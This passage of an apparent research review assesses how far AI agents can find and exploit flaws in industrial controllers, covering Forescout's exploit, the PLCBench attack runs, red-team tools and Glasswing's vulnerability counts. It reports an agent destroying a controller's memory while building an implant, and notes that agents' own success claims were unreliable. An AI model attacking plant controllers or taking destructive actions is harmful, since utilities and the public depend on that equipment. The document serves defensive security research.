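Claude first confirmed the flaw in the second controller and produced an input that crashed it. Getting the controller to run the researchers' code took much longer. Claude spent many sessions on wrong explanations and unrelated parts of the firmware, and several sessions reached their text limit before it found the cause of the failures. The researchers switched to a more capable model, steered it away from dead ends and helped it interpret the firmware. With this help, Claude produced an exploit that worked without a password.

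The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. These figures exclude the earlier sessions and the researchers' time. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job sooner and more cheaply without AI.

The cost of repeating such work is more worrying than the cost of doing it once. After Claude had solved the main problem, it wrote two working demonstration programs in 12 minutes. Adapting an exploit to 50 controller models at $536 each would cost about $27,000 in fees for the final stage, which many criminal groups could afford. They would currently also need an expert to supervise all 50 attempts, but if AI models come to need less supervision, the fees may be most of the cost.

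Those programs made the controller send harmless messages over the network but did not operate any machinery. In earlier research, Forescout had used the original exploit in a scenario where an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge, and that took considerable expertise and effort. Such an exploit can therefore give an attacker more control than ordinary commands do, but the attacker still has to understand the machine.

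*VEXAIoT* (2026) describes a more automated system, in which one AI agent looks for known flaws and another attacks them. It exploited flaws without human help, but the tests used IoTGoat and Metasploitable, two practice systems deliberately built with weaknesses. Students have published many solutions for such systems, and the models' training data may well include them. The agents could also use ready-made attack tools, whereas Forescout had to produce a new exploit because its existing one did not fit the controller.

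### From the controller to the physical process

An intruder who can send commands to a pumping station's controller may still fail to empty its tank. The intruder might change a stored value that the pump program never uses, or one that the program overwrites on its next cycle. Even a change that reaches the pumps may lower the water only slightly before the control loop corrects the level.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured in *PLCBench* how often AI agents get past these obstacles. They connected four commercial PLCs to computer simulations of four industrial processes and tested five language models in 240 runs averaging about half an hour each. Each agent started with a network connection to the controller and the controller's address. It also had a description of the process, a harmful effect to achieve, readings from the simulation and public software for industrial protocols.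 It had to work out which protocol the controller used and which stored values mattered.

Zhou and colleagues judged each run by applying fixed rules to separate recordings of the network traffic, the controller and the process. They ignored the agent's own claims of success. The table shows how far the runs got. Its second figure was calculated by subtraction.

| Furthest point reached | Runs |
|---|---|
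| No valid reading from the controller | 98 |
| A valid reading, but no change to a value the process uses | 5 |
| A change to such a value, but the chosen effect did not last | 62 |
| The chosen physical effect lasted | 75 |

The agents achieved the lasting effect in 75 of 240 runs (31%). In 98 runs (41%), they could not communicate with the controller well enough to get a reading. In the other 142, they changed something relevant 137 times but produced the lasting effect only 75 times. Counting every accepted command as a successful attack would have nearly doubled the success rate.

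Among runs in which the agent had changed a relevant value, 64% reached the goal when the agent had fuller readings of the process, compared with 44% when it had limited ones. A plant therefore has a reason to protect its measurements as well as its controls. This is difficult in practice because an intruder who takes over the operators' screen sees the same levels and alarms as the operators.

The agents used the controllers' ordinary network interfaces, so patching would not have stopped them. They succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process. If each attempt had the average 31% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed about two-thirds of the time. In a real plant, though, a failed attempt might alert the operators, who could switch to manual control before the next one.

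The simulations also simplified real processes. A real tank has sticking valves, delayed readings and a crew who know how it normally behaves, and some plants have a separate safety system that would shut the process down. But the agents had to achieve and sustain one chosen effect, and an attacker satisfied with any disruption would have an easier task.

Jimmy Wylie, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, had less success when he used Claude and other AI coding assistants to recreate FrostyGoop, an existing industrial malware program. According to IIoT World's report on his talk at the S4x26 conference, the assistants sped up parts of the work but had trouble with the details of industrial protocols such as DNP3, and Wylie still needed engineering knowledge and equipment to test on.

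IIoT World concludes that AI does not lower the expertise needed, but one researcher's attempt is too little evidence for that conclusion. FrostyGoop uses a different protocol, Modbus, so the trouble with DNP3 does not explain why FrostyGoop was hard to recreate. The agents in PLCBench had no human expert to help, but they could experiment on a real controller, which gave them the test equipment that Wylie found essential. A criminal would have to buy or build such equipment, or practise on the victim's plant.

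In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe a test of their agent system, CAI, on a commercial heat pump. CAI obtained login details for the pump and showed that it could change the heating settings remotely. They call this work semi-autonomous in one place and say in another that it involved no human intervention. They told the manufacturer about the weaknesses in June 2025. More than 120 days later, the weaknesses had not been fixed, although the fix required only a change of settings and no downtime.

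### Replaying known attacks and solving puzzles

Defenders also imitate attackers to find out whether their alarms and firewalls work. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built a system called ALOHA to do this. A researcher describes an attack in ordinary language, and Claude carries it out with tools PNNL wrote in advance. PNNL tried ALOHA on a model water-treatment plant that the laboratory runs for CISA.

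Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that a system using Claude Sonnet 4 reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. The attack had more than 100 steps (PNNL, 2026). PNNL estimated how long people would need rather than timing them, and the three hours exclude the time spent writing the tools. In one run, a prepared tool failed and Claude switched to another known method that did the same job. The test took place in summer 2025, and newer models could probably do more with the same tools.

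When software can carry out a test attack quickly, a plant's engineers can change a firewall rule and repeat the attack the same day to see whether the rule stops it. If each attack took weeks, they would probably test a defence once and then assume it kept working. An attacker could rehearse with similar software, but would need a copy of the plant or something close to it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered CAI in a 48-hour contest that Dragos held in October 2025 for more than 1,000 teams. CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and briefly held first place. It finished sixth, although the researchers stopped it after 24 hours. People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave CAI small hints. They also took every official hint, which lost them some points.

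The researchers write that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. One of those teams took more than 20 hours, which slowed the average. The fastest human team was ten minutes behind CAI. When CAI stopped, it had the same number of points, before deductions for hints, as the team that eventually won.

The challenges mostly involved examining event logs, recorded network traffic and suspicious programs. This is closer to investigating an attack than to controlling a pump, so the result is better evidence of how AI could help a utility's security staff than of how it could help an intruder. Small utilities have few people who can read industrial network traffic. A tool that can do this needs only a copy of the recordings, so its mistakes cannot damage the plant.

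### When an agent damages the equipment

Forescout's researchers then opened a new session and asked Claude to develop the demonstration programs into an implant, a hidden program through which an attacker can keep sending instructions to the controller. Claude tried increasingly complex versions, but one overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory, and the controller never worked again.

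In the 2013 fuzzing experiment, switching the PLC off and on was enough to revive it, but Forescout's controller needed replacing. In a laboratory, that means buying another controller and losing some time. At the pumping station, the utility would have to work the pumps by hand until it found a replacement and loaded the program, and a discontinued model might be hard to find. The same mistake would have achieved the goal of an attacker who only wanted to stop the pumps, but an attacker who wanted secret access for later use would have lost it and revealed the break-in.

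AI agents could therefore make unskilled attackers more destructive without making them better at producing a specific effect. The difficulty of producing a chosen effect after reaching a controller protects a plant from precise sabotage, but it offers less protection against someone who experiments carelessly with a live controller. There is no reliable estimate of how often such experiments would cause damage, since Forescout's accident involved one device and an unusually difficult task.

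Forescout considers mistakes by agents that plant owners have authorised a more urgent risk. For example, a utility might ask an agent to check its controllers for flaws, and the agent could stop a pump or destroy a controller even if it had permission for every action it took. This is another reason to test on spare equipment or a model plant, as PNNL did.

To guard against such accidents, Zhou and colleagues limited how often agents could send requests, prohibited changes to the management of the controller, and reset the equipment between runs. These rules protected the laboratory's PLCs, but an attacker's agent need not follow them. PLCBench wasn't designed to measure accidental damage, and may therefore underestimate how much agents would do without such limits.

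Failed attempts can reveal an intruder. Claude crashed Forescout's controller repeatedly before the exploit worked, and Forescout advises plants to watch for repeated crashes, unusual protocols and unexpected outgoing messages. These signs should stand out in a control network if somebody monitors it. Many operators would probably treat the first crash as an equipment fault and restart the controller.

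### Why the results differ

The two tests involved different kinds of work, which may explain why Forescout's result looks discouraging for attackers while Booz Allen's looks alarming. Forescout had to understand closed firmware in great detail, because a slightly wrong exploit usually just crashes the device. Booz Allen's test involved moving through a network. An agent can often do this with ordinary logins and commands, which models have seen many examples of, and can try another route if one fails. Booz Allen's models would not necessarily do well at Forescout's task.

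Neither PLCBench nor Forescout's main experiment required the AI to discover a new flaw. PLCBench used the controllers' normal functions, and Forescout started from a flaw it knew well. Claude identified what may be a separate, previously unknown flaw in the WAGO firmware, which the researchers set aside for later study. A complete attack that required finding a new flaw first would take longer than the 8 hours and 32 minutes. But an attacker has little reason to look for one while plants still use controllers that accept commands from anyone.

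The type of equipment matters for attacks, as it does for fuzzing, because an agent can retry quickly on a simulation, while a real controller is slower and can break. Zhou and colleagues used real PLCs with simulated processes. Their success rate is good evidence about the communication between an agent and a PLC, but weaker evidence about how an attack would affect the pipes and pumps of a particular plant.

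Human help is harder to compare, because people can provide it before a test as well as during it. Forescout's expert intervened throughout. PNNL's researchers wrote the attack tools beforehand, and AISI gave its models access to the network. Zhou and colleagues let the agents work alone but supplied a connection to the controller and a view of the process. Multiplying these success rates together would not give a valid estimate of the chance of a complete attack, because the tests used different models and the stages do not form a continuous sequence.

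Several of the testers make money from industrial security. Forescout and Dragos sell products for protecting industrial networks, and Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises services to industrial companies. Alias Robotics, which employs Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, makes CAI and uses the contest result to promote it in *Dragos OT CTF 2025*. Anthropic sells the model that PNNL used. AISI and PNNL are public institutions, and Zhou and colleagues work at universities.

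These interests do not all favour the same conclusion. A company that sells protection against AI attackers benefits from alarming results, but Forescout reported its high costs and its broken controller, and the account of Wylie's talk plays down the threat. Booz Allen's case is the most awkward because, according to ExecutiveBiz, it introduced a product for misleading AI attackers together with a report on the danger they pose, and called for enforceable deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to show that they are ready. Booz Allen checked the measurements in its ranking against network logs, which makes them more credible, but it also chose which networks to test.

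Defences may matter more than any of these differences. In two-hour sessions, Booz Allen tested AI attackers against automatic blocking combined with decoys, such as false login details that lead an intruder away from valuable machines. It reports that the combination reduced the attackers' coverage of the network by more than 95%. However, Booz Allen sells the decoys, and coverage is an imperfect measure of safety because the part attackers still reached could include the engineering workstation. Attackers who know about the decoys may also learn to avoid them. AISI is developing ranges with active defences, which would allow an independent test.

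## Flaws found by automated tools in software in use

Automated tools were finding flaws in widely used software long before AI agents existed. Since 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. By Google's count, it had helped maintainers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects by May 2025, or roughly 1,500 a year.

Google's AI agent Big Sleep found far fewer flaws. In late 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a small database engine used in phones, browsers and many connected devices. Existing fuzzing had missed the error, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found.

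In January 2026 the OpenSSL project, which maintains one of the most widely used encryption libraries, fixed 12 flaws in a single release. AISLE, a security start-up, had found all 12 with its AI system. OpenSSL's developers rated one high in severity, one moderate and ten low. The number of flaws was more surprising than their severity, because fuzzers and human reviewers had been examining this code for years.

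### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source projects. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for websites, found 2,000 flaws in its main systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

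Outsiders cannot check these totals, because the partners mostly repair their own products in private. The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the dashboard's text as of May.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
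| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those Claude rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (same group) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that no one has looked at yet. Anthropic sends some candidates to maintainers without checking them first, often at the maintainers' request, so the steps do not form a simple sequence. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had been sent this way. Of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 after checking them. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has also held back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

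In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before publication. Anthropic was probably missing unannounced patches. And the maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November, the first reason no longer applied to any flaw reported in May. The share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the 12% understates the maintainers' progress because thousands of the reports were only weeks old. About 2,300 reports had gone out by early September. If all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, maintainers had fixed about 27% of them. The true share could be lower, since some of the patches were for later reports, or higher, since some of the 2,300 turned out to be duplicates.

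Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports, so most had not been ignored. Companies that repair their own code patch it faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, its customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers. A controller manufacturer would be more like those businesses, at least until it had to test and release the new firmware.

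Glasswing's open-source work has produced 629 patches in about seven months, or roughly 1,100 a year, which is below the long-run average for OSS-Fuzz. Its partners may have made far more repairs privately.

### 217 fixes or 629

In November, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It relies on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276, the ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported, and Anthropic had not yet reported the other 193.

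The 217 and the 4,866 add up to 5,083, close to the dashboard's 5,087, so the two sources give nearly the same number of flaws known to maintainers. Their counts of fixes differ. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 includes every patch maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed".

The choice between the ledger and the dashboard matters most for the trend. VulnCheck notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and 2 November, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates. But Garrity (2026), who wrote both of VulnCheck's reviews, had noted 421 patches on the dashboard in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By that count, maintainers produced 208 more patches in the same two months. Even so, that is only one new patch for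 every 57 new candidates.

VulnCheck also misreads the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in those two months, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise doesn't show whether anyone else had found the flaws.

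In early October, Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 unchecked reports that it had sent to maintainers. A month later the figure was 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time on many of the excluded reports before anyone noticed that they were duplicates.

There is a little evidence on how often different searchers find the same flaw. Garrity identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier post, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. The ledger listed 202 fixed findings in September. If the 18 were among them, someone else had found the flaw first in about 9% of cases, which is between RAND's 6% and the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because the ledger gives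 details mainly for flaws that already have patches, and a maintainer may remove a flaw by accident while rewriting the code.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the model, and Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement. Cornelißen runs a small AI search for flaws in open-source projects. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes the fix rate to checking every finding and sending a reproducible proof with it. His search sent an average of about eight reports to each project and Glasswing sent about seven and a half, so a lighter load per project does not explain his better result. However, the number of Glasswing reports varied widely between projects, and some received dozens.

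### How many reports are right

The security firms that check Glasswing's candidate flaws confirmed 94.2% of those they examined. They had examined only 17% of the candidates, prioritizing those that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

The curl project had a very different experience. Its software transfers data over networks and is part of a huge number of products, including connected devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, the project had published 34 of them by early November. Of the 25 it had decided on by then, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. The other nine were still undecided. In May, hours of checking had reduced five findings that Mythos Preview had presented as confirmed to one low-severity flaw.

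Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl, so its results are probably worse than average. The two rates also measure different things. A firm decides whether the code contains a real security error. A maintainer also considers whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and whether the project committed to protecting against that kind of misuse. A confirmed flaw still counts towards the 94.2% if the maintainer decides not to fix it. Anthropic explains this on the dashboard and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

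Anthropic has since moved more of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's capacity to validate findings by hand remains the bottleneck, and offers projects regular scans whose results go straight to them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many cannot. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, which attackers can also read, because it receives so many reports from all sources.

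Whoever finds a flaw usually gives it its first severity rating. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers have reasons to play down flaws in their own code, but the security firms also disagreed with Claude, confirming only 62% of its high or critical ratings in May. The headline figure of 10,000 high or critical flaws comes from the partners, and no one outside has re-rated those flaws.

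Even a fair severity rating may not suit an industrial plant. An error that only crashes a program is a nuisance in a browser, because the user can reopen it, but the same error in the pumping station's controller stops the pumps.

### A hundred thousand flaws in a year

The organisations that assign CVE numbers recorded more than 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck says that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Flaws credited to Glasswing account for very little of the increase. VulnCheck could trace 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

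Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. Because the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, to about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share applied to all of 2025. Some of the increase may come from better detection of attacks, but attackers have had little time to use flaws published in the autumn, so the count may still rise.

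Flaws found by AI seem about as useful to attackers as other flaws. A VulnCheck study, covered by the French site Developpez.com in *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*, found that attackers had exploited 1.3% of AI-found flaws, about the same share as for the rest. They had exploited two of the 442 CVEs traced to Anthropic, compared with the six expected at the general rate. Because the numbers are small and the flaws are recent, this gap is weak evidence that the flaws Glasswing found matter less.

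CISA keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and had added 217 to it in 2026 by 10 November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). The number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger is also 217, by coincidence. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching tools, told Krebs that 44% of the year's exploited flaws were in devices at the edge of a network and in tools for remote access and IT management. The pumping station's remote-access gateway is in this group, which is another reason to patch it first.

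The number of flaws fixed in Microsoft's monthly updates grew quickly. A year earlier the company was fixing about 100 a month. *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes* (Krebs, 2026) gives nearly 200 for June, more than 570 for July and 398 for August. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 in September, more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November. The October total was higher than that for all of 2020, its previous record year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company credits language models for the number of flaws found.

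A plant's engineering workstation typically runs Windows, so these fixes matter there. A larger monthly batch leaves the plant with more changed code to test, though not necessarily more restarts.

Microsoft's figures cannot be compared directly with Glasswing's. Microsoft announces a flaw when it has a fix, so its record would show every flaw as fixed even if thousands of other known flaws were not. Anthropic publishes its backlog of unfixed flaws and has been criticized for the size of that backlog.

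### Four old flaws in EPICS

The Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS) is open-source software that laboratories use to run particle accelerators, fusion experiments and other machines. It does much the same work as the controllers and operator screens in an industrial plant. In October 2026 CISA published four flaws in EPICS Base, the core of the software. Kovacs (2026), in *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software*, writes that attackers could use the flaws to crash control processes, and that one critical flaw could let them run their own code.

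Cipher, an autonomous research system from the company Causal Security, found all four flaws. In The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, says that the flaws had been in the code for between 14.5 and 31.5 years, which dates the oldest to about 1995. Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS and found them in three hours and 49 minutes. It also demonstrated that one of the memory errors was real.

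Krell attributes the flaws to the developers' priorities. They needed software that would hold a particle beam steady for decades, so they valued predictable timing and continuous operation. They wrote it in languages that require programmers to manage memory by hand, which makes memory errors easy to introduce. One of its main protocols grants permission to change settings based on the identity of the user and the computer, without cryptographic proof of either. An intruder on the control network might therefore get some commands accepted by giving a false name. Exploiting the four flaws requires no login, and the worst of them lets an attacker do more than the protocol's own commands allow.

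He also thinks the case changes which software is worth searching for flaws. When an expert needed months to understand an unfamiliar program, attackers and defenders both concentrated on famous products and left obscure software alone. Cipher did it in an afternoon. If this holds for other industrial software, the chance of rediscovery, Rescorla's *r*, may no longer be low for little-known controllers.

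One success is weak evidence for that. The three hours and 49 minutes do not include the work of the people who checked the flaws, coordinated their publication and wrote the patches. The figure is also no guide to how often Cipher finds flaws, since it may have searched many other programs without result. EPICS also has public source code, which most controllers do not. Roland Lindsey of Finite State, a company that analyses firmware, goes further than Krell, saying in the same article that detecting serious flaws in firmware "is now trivial". That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' experiment, in which all 98 crashes they traced were faults of the emulation.

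The developers fixed the flaws in version 7.0.11 of EPICS Base, and laboratories with older versions can install a corrected edition where one exists. No vendor sends out monthly updates, so each laboratory has to rebuild its own control system. Krell says that many put this off for years because it means stopping experiments. He recommends that, until they rebuild, laboratories restrict which machines can contact the controllers, which is also suitable protection for an unpatched PLC.

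### Shared components and vendors' advisories

Some of Glasswing's findings affect industrial products indirectly. The dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in open62541, an open-source library for OPC UA, a protocol that industrial machines from different makers use to exchange data. The flaw appears there under two CVE numbers, so a count of CVEs includes it twice.

The dashboard lists 13 CVEs, from 12 findings, in wolfSSL, an encryption library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. The most serious flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a server's identity. The library's developers have patched it, but Anthropic's count of patches doesn't cover updates to the devices that use the library. A vibration sensor that relied on the old version might send its readings to an impostor, or accept instructions from one, until its maker adopts the new version and the utility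 installs it.

Other flaws in the same library may not affect the sensor. Several concern encryption methods that few products use and that a device maker can leave out. A flaw's age does not show whether an attacker can reach it. A 30-year-old error may have survived because nobody looked for it, as in EPICS, or because no input ever reaches it.

It is difficult to tell how many flaws AI has found in equipment from large industrial manufacturers such as Siemens, Schneider Electric and Rockwell Automation. Security advisories usually credit a person or a company, and the CVE format's field for naming a tool is optional. To trace the 442 CVEs to Anthropic, Garrity had to combine CVE records, other advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and the ledger, and read some advisories by hand. A count for industrial equipment would take similar work and would still miss flaws found by researchers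 who used an AI agent without mentioning it. The EPICS case stands out partly because Causal Security wanted its system to get the credit.

Dragos has joined Glasswing, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions further members from the power and water industries. In Lavender's *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*, the company's technology chief says Dragos is searching its own products with Mythos Preview and will share what it learns about AI and OT software. The announcement contains no results. The Dragos platform monitors industrial networks and does not control machinery, so even good results would apply more to the software around a controller than to the controller itself. Nozomi Networks' prediction that AI tools will have more difficulty with industrial equipment remains largely untested outside the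 laboratory.

### Flaws that attackers keep to themselves

All these counts come from people who report what they find. An attacker who finds a flaw in a controller has good reason to keep it secret, so others learn of the discovery only if the attacker uses the flaw and somebody notices.

Of the roughly 2,900 flaws Microsoft fixed in its August, October and November 2026 updates, it knew of three that attackers were already using, or about one in a thousand. This is the share of flaws found by defenders that attackers had been caught using. The models of offence and defence instead need the share of flaws found by attackers that defenders have also found, which nobody can calculate without a list of the attackers' finds.

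In July 2025, Google described a rare case in which an automated tool found a flaw that attackers also knew about. Google's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unpublished flaw in SQLite, and Big Sleep used those clues to find it in time for the developers to fix it. Because the search relied on those clues, the case is poor evidence of how often an ordinary search would find a flaw that attackers already know about. That overlap is even harder to estimate for industrial equipment, because a state that wants to be able to stop a town's pumps during a war may leave a flaw unused for years.

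## Measurements and surveys of patching in industrial plants

Whether better tools for finding vulnerabilities help or harm a plant depends largely on how quickly it installs fixes, and no one seems to have published measurements of this for industrial equipment. To measure it, researchers would need to know who owns each affected device, when the owner installed the fix, and when attackers first had a working exploit. Plants rarely tell outsiders what they have installed. Reviews of vendors' advisories at least show whether a fix exists. Internet scans sometimes reveal the firmware on badly protected controllers, and surveys record what operators say they do about patching.

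Researchers have used indirect evidence of patching for years. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) studied industrial devices visible from the internet. They wrote that owners usually put off patches until a scheduled production outage. Later sources agree, but few give the number of days owners wait.

### What the advisories offer

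Dragos publishes a yearly report that combines a review of published flaws with evidence from its customers' networks and from incidents. *Launched* (Dragos, 2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of advisories had neither a patch nor any other protective measure. The company's press release on Business Wire gives the figure as 26% and says that 25% of the flaws in two US government databases had the wrong severity score. The share of advisories without a patch is probably higher than 26%, because that figure excludes advisories that offer only another measure, such as a firewall rule.

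Dragos sorts flaws by how soon a plant should act. It put 3% in a group called "Now" (2% in the press release). Another 71% can wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, and 27% need no action. Dragos decides which scores are wrong and which flaws are urgent, and it also sells the advice that plants need when a vendor offers none. It says it had to supply its own protective measures in 52% of cases. In several incidents, Dragos told a vendor about a flaw that attackers were using, then waited more than 90 days for the vendor to publish an advisory while attacks continued elsewhere.

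Plants also run a lot of ordinary software, whose vendors tend to assume that customers will patch. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) reviewed the 1,391 entries then on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. They estimated that 65% could plausibly turn up in an OT network, although only two entries concerned industrial control software as such. Operating systems such as Windows were the largest group, at about a quarter of the list. For 82% of the flaws, the vendor offered no alternative to the patch or had published no advisory. Another 5% came with advice too general to act on, and the remaining 13% had a specific alternative.

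An AI model sorted the products by type from their names and descriptions, so the 65% figure is approximate. People read the advisories, and a second reviewer checked a tenth of the entries. The two reviewers agreed less often about alternatives to patching than about most other points, probably because this information is hard to find on vendors' websites. A small utility would have the same difficulty finding it. About three-quarters of the advisories were web pages that a person has to read, and only 12% used the current standard format that software can match against a list of equipment.

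NIST now assigns fewer of the severity scores that should help the utility decide what to read first. Since April 2026, according to Nozomi Networks' *Zero-Days at AI Speed*, it has added scores and lists of affected products only for priority groups, such as flaws that attackers already use and flaws in software that the US government runs. Industry estimates put these groups at 15% to 20% of new flaws. Vendors can still publish their own scores, but Dragos's review suggests that a plant should not rely on them too heavily.

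### Counting exposed controllers

Scanning companies send short messages to public internet addresses and record which ones reply in an industrial protocol. Their totals depend heavily on what each company counts. In its *state of the internet 2026 preview* (2026), the scanning company Censys reports an average of 134,000 addresses with industrial services in early 2026, about 4% more than in 2024. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, reports that the security company Bitsight found about 180,000 a month during 2025, using 15 protocols. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) reports nearly 20 million "OT-related" devices, about 150 times Censys's figure, a difference that must come mainly from the definition used.

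Trends are about as hard to establish. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2024), which monitors threats for the US training organisation SANS, reports that in May 2021 Censys data showed 74,200 exposed systems and data from the search engine Shodan showed 80,800. At that time, the number seemed to be falling. In late 2024, the Censys press release *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) gave a figure almost twice as high. Censys now gives 129,000 for 2024. The newer figure counts machines instead of services, and in August 2026 Censys removed some that were probably not industrial devices. Umbelino tracked 13 protocols in the same way through 2024 and 2025, and found that exposure peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000.

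Counts for a single maker are easier to compare over time. After attackers interfered with Rockwell controllers at US water utilities in July 2026, Forescout (2026) found 4,407 exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide. Using the same search engine, it found that the number had fallen 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. Some owners presumably followed the repeated advice to disconnect their controllers, though others may have retired old equipment.

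Censys, in *CISA Alert* (2026), found 2,945 Rockwell machines in the United States on 30 July, while the security company Flare found 1,610 over the same period. Flare's researcher Cheek explains the difference in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026). Sites often have several addresses, so there are about 1.5 addresses per installation. About a third of the machines in the Censys data are mobile modems with a controller behind them. Some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Cheek estimates that between 1,600 and 2,100 US installations are reachable at any moment.

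He also found that many controllers appear in some collections but not others. A single collection returned 1,512 US controllers, and a month of collecting returned 2,810. Umbelino attributes this to devices changing addresses, but Cheek used serial numbers to follow 2,623 devices and found that only 28 had changed address. The controllers had apparently lost their connections and then regained them. A utility that checks its own addresses once and finds nothing may have checked while a connection was down. For the same reason, the fall in Censys's US count from 3,891 in April to 2,945 in July doesn't prove that anyone deliberately took devices offline.

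### Old firmware on exposed devices

Many Rockwell controllers reveal their model and firmware version to anyone who queries them. According to Security Affairs, Censys data from April 2026 showed that exposed controllers often ran outdated firmware. Forescout reported that 19 of 22 exposed controllers (86%) in cities where attackers had struck had firmware with a denial-of-service flaw from 2017, which lets an attacker stop the device from working. The flaw had entered the catalogue nearly nine years earlier.

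Fifteen of the 22 devices behind the 86% figure probably belong to one owner, because they had neighbouring addresses, similar serial numbers and largely the same firmware. One utility's decision not to update could therefore account for most of the result. To use the flaw, an attacker also needs a protocol that the owner may have switched off, which Forescout could not check. About 8% of the exposed Rockwell controllers belong to a family that Rockwell discontinued in 2022 and does not plan to patch again.

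Scans also miss most of the relevant equipment, because a controller behind a well-managed firewall never appears in them. An owner who leaves a controller on the public internet is probably careless about firmware too, so the share of exposed devices with old firmware is likely to be higher than the share in industry as a whole. That share is still useful evidence about small, remote sites like the pumping station, where an installer may have added a mobile modem years ago without telling anyone.

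### What operators report

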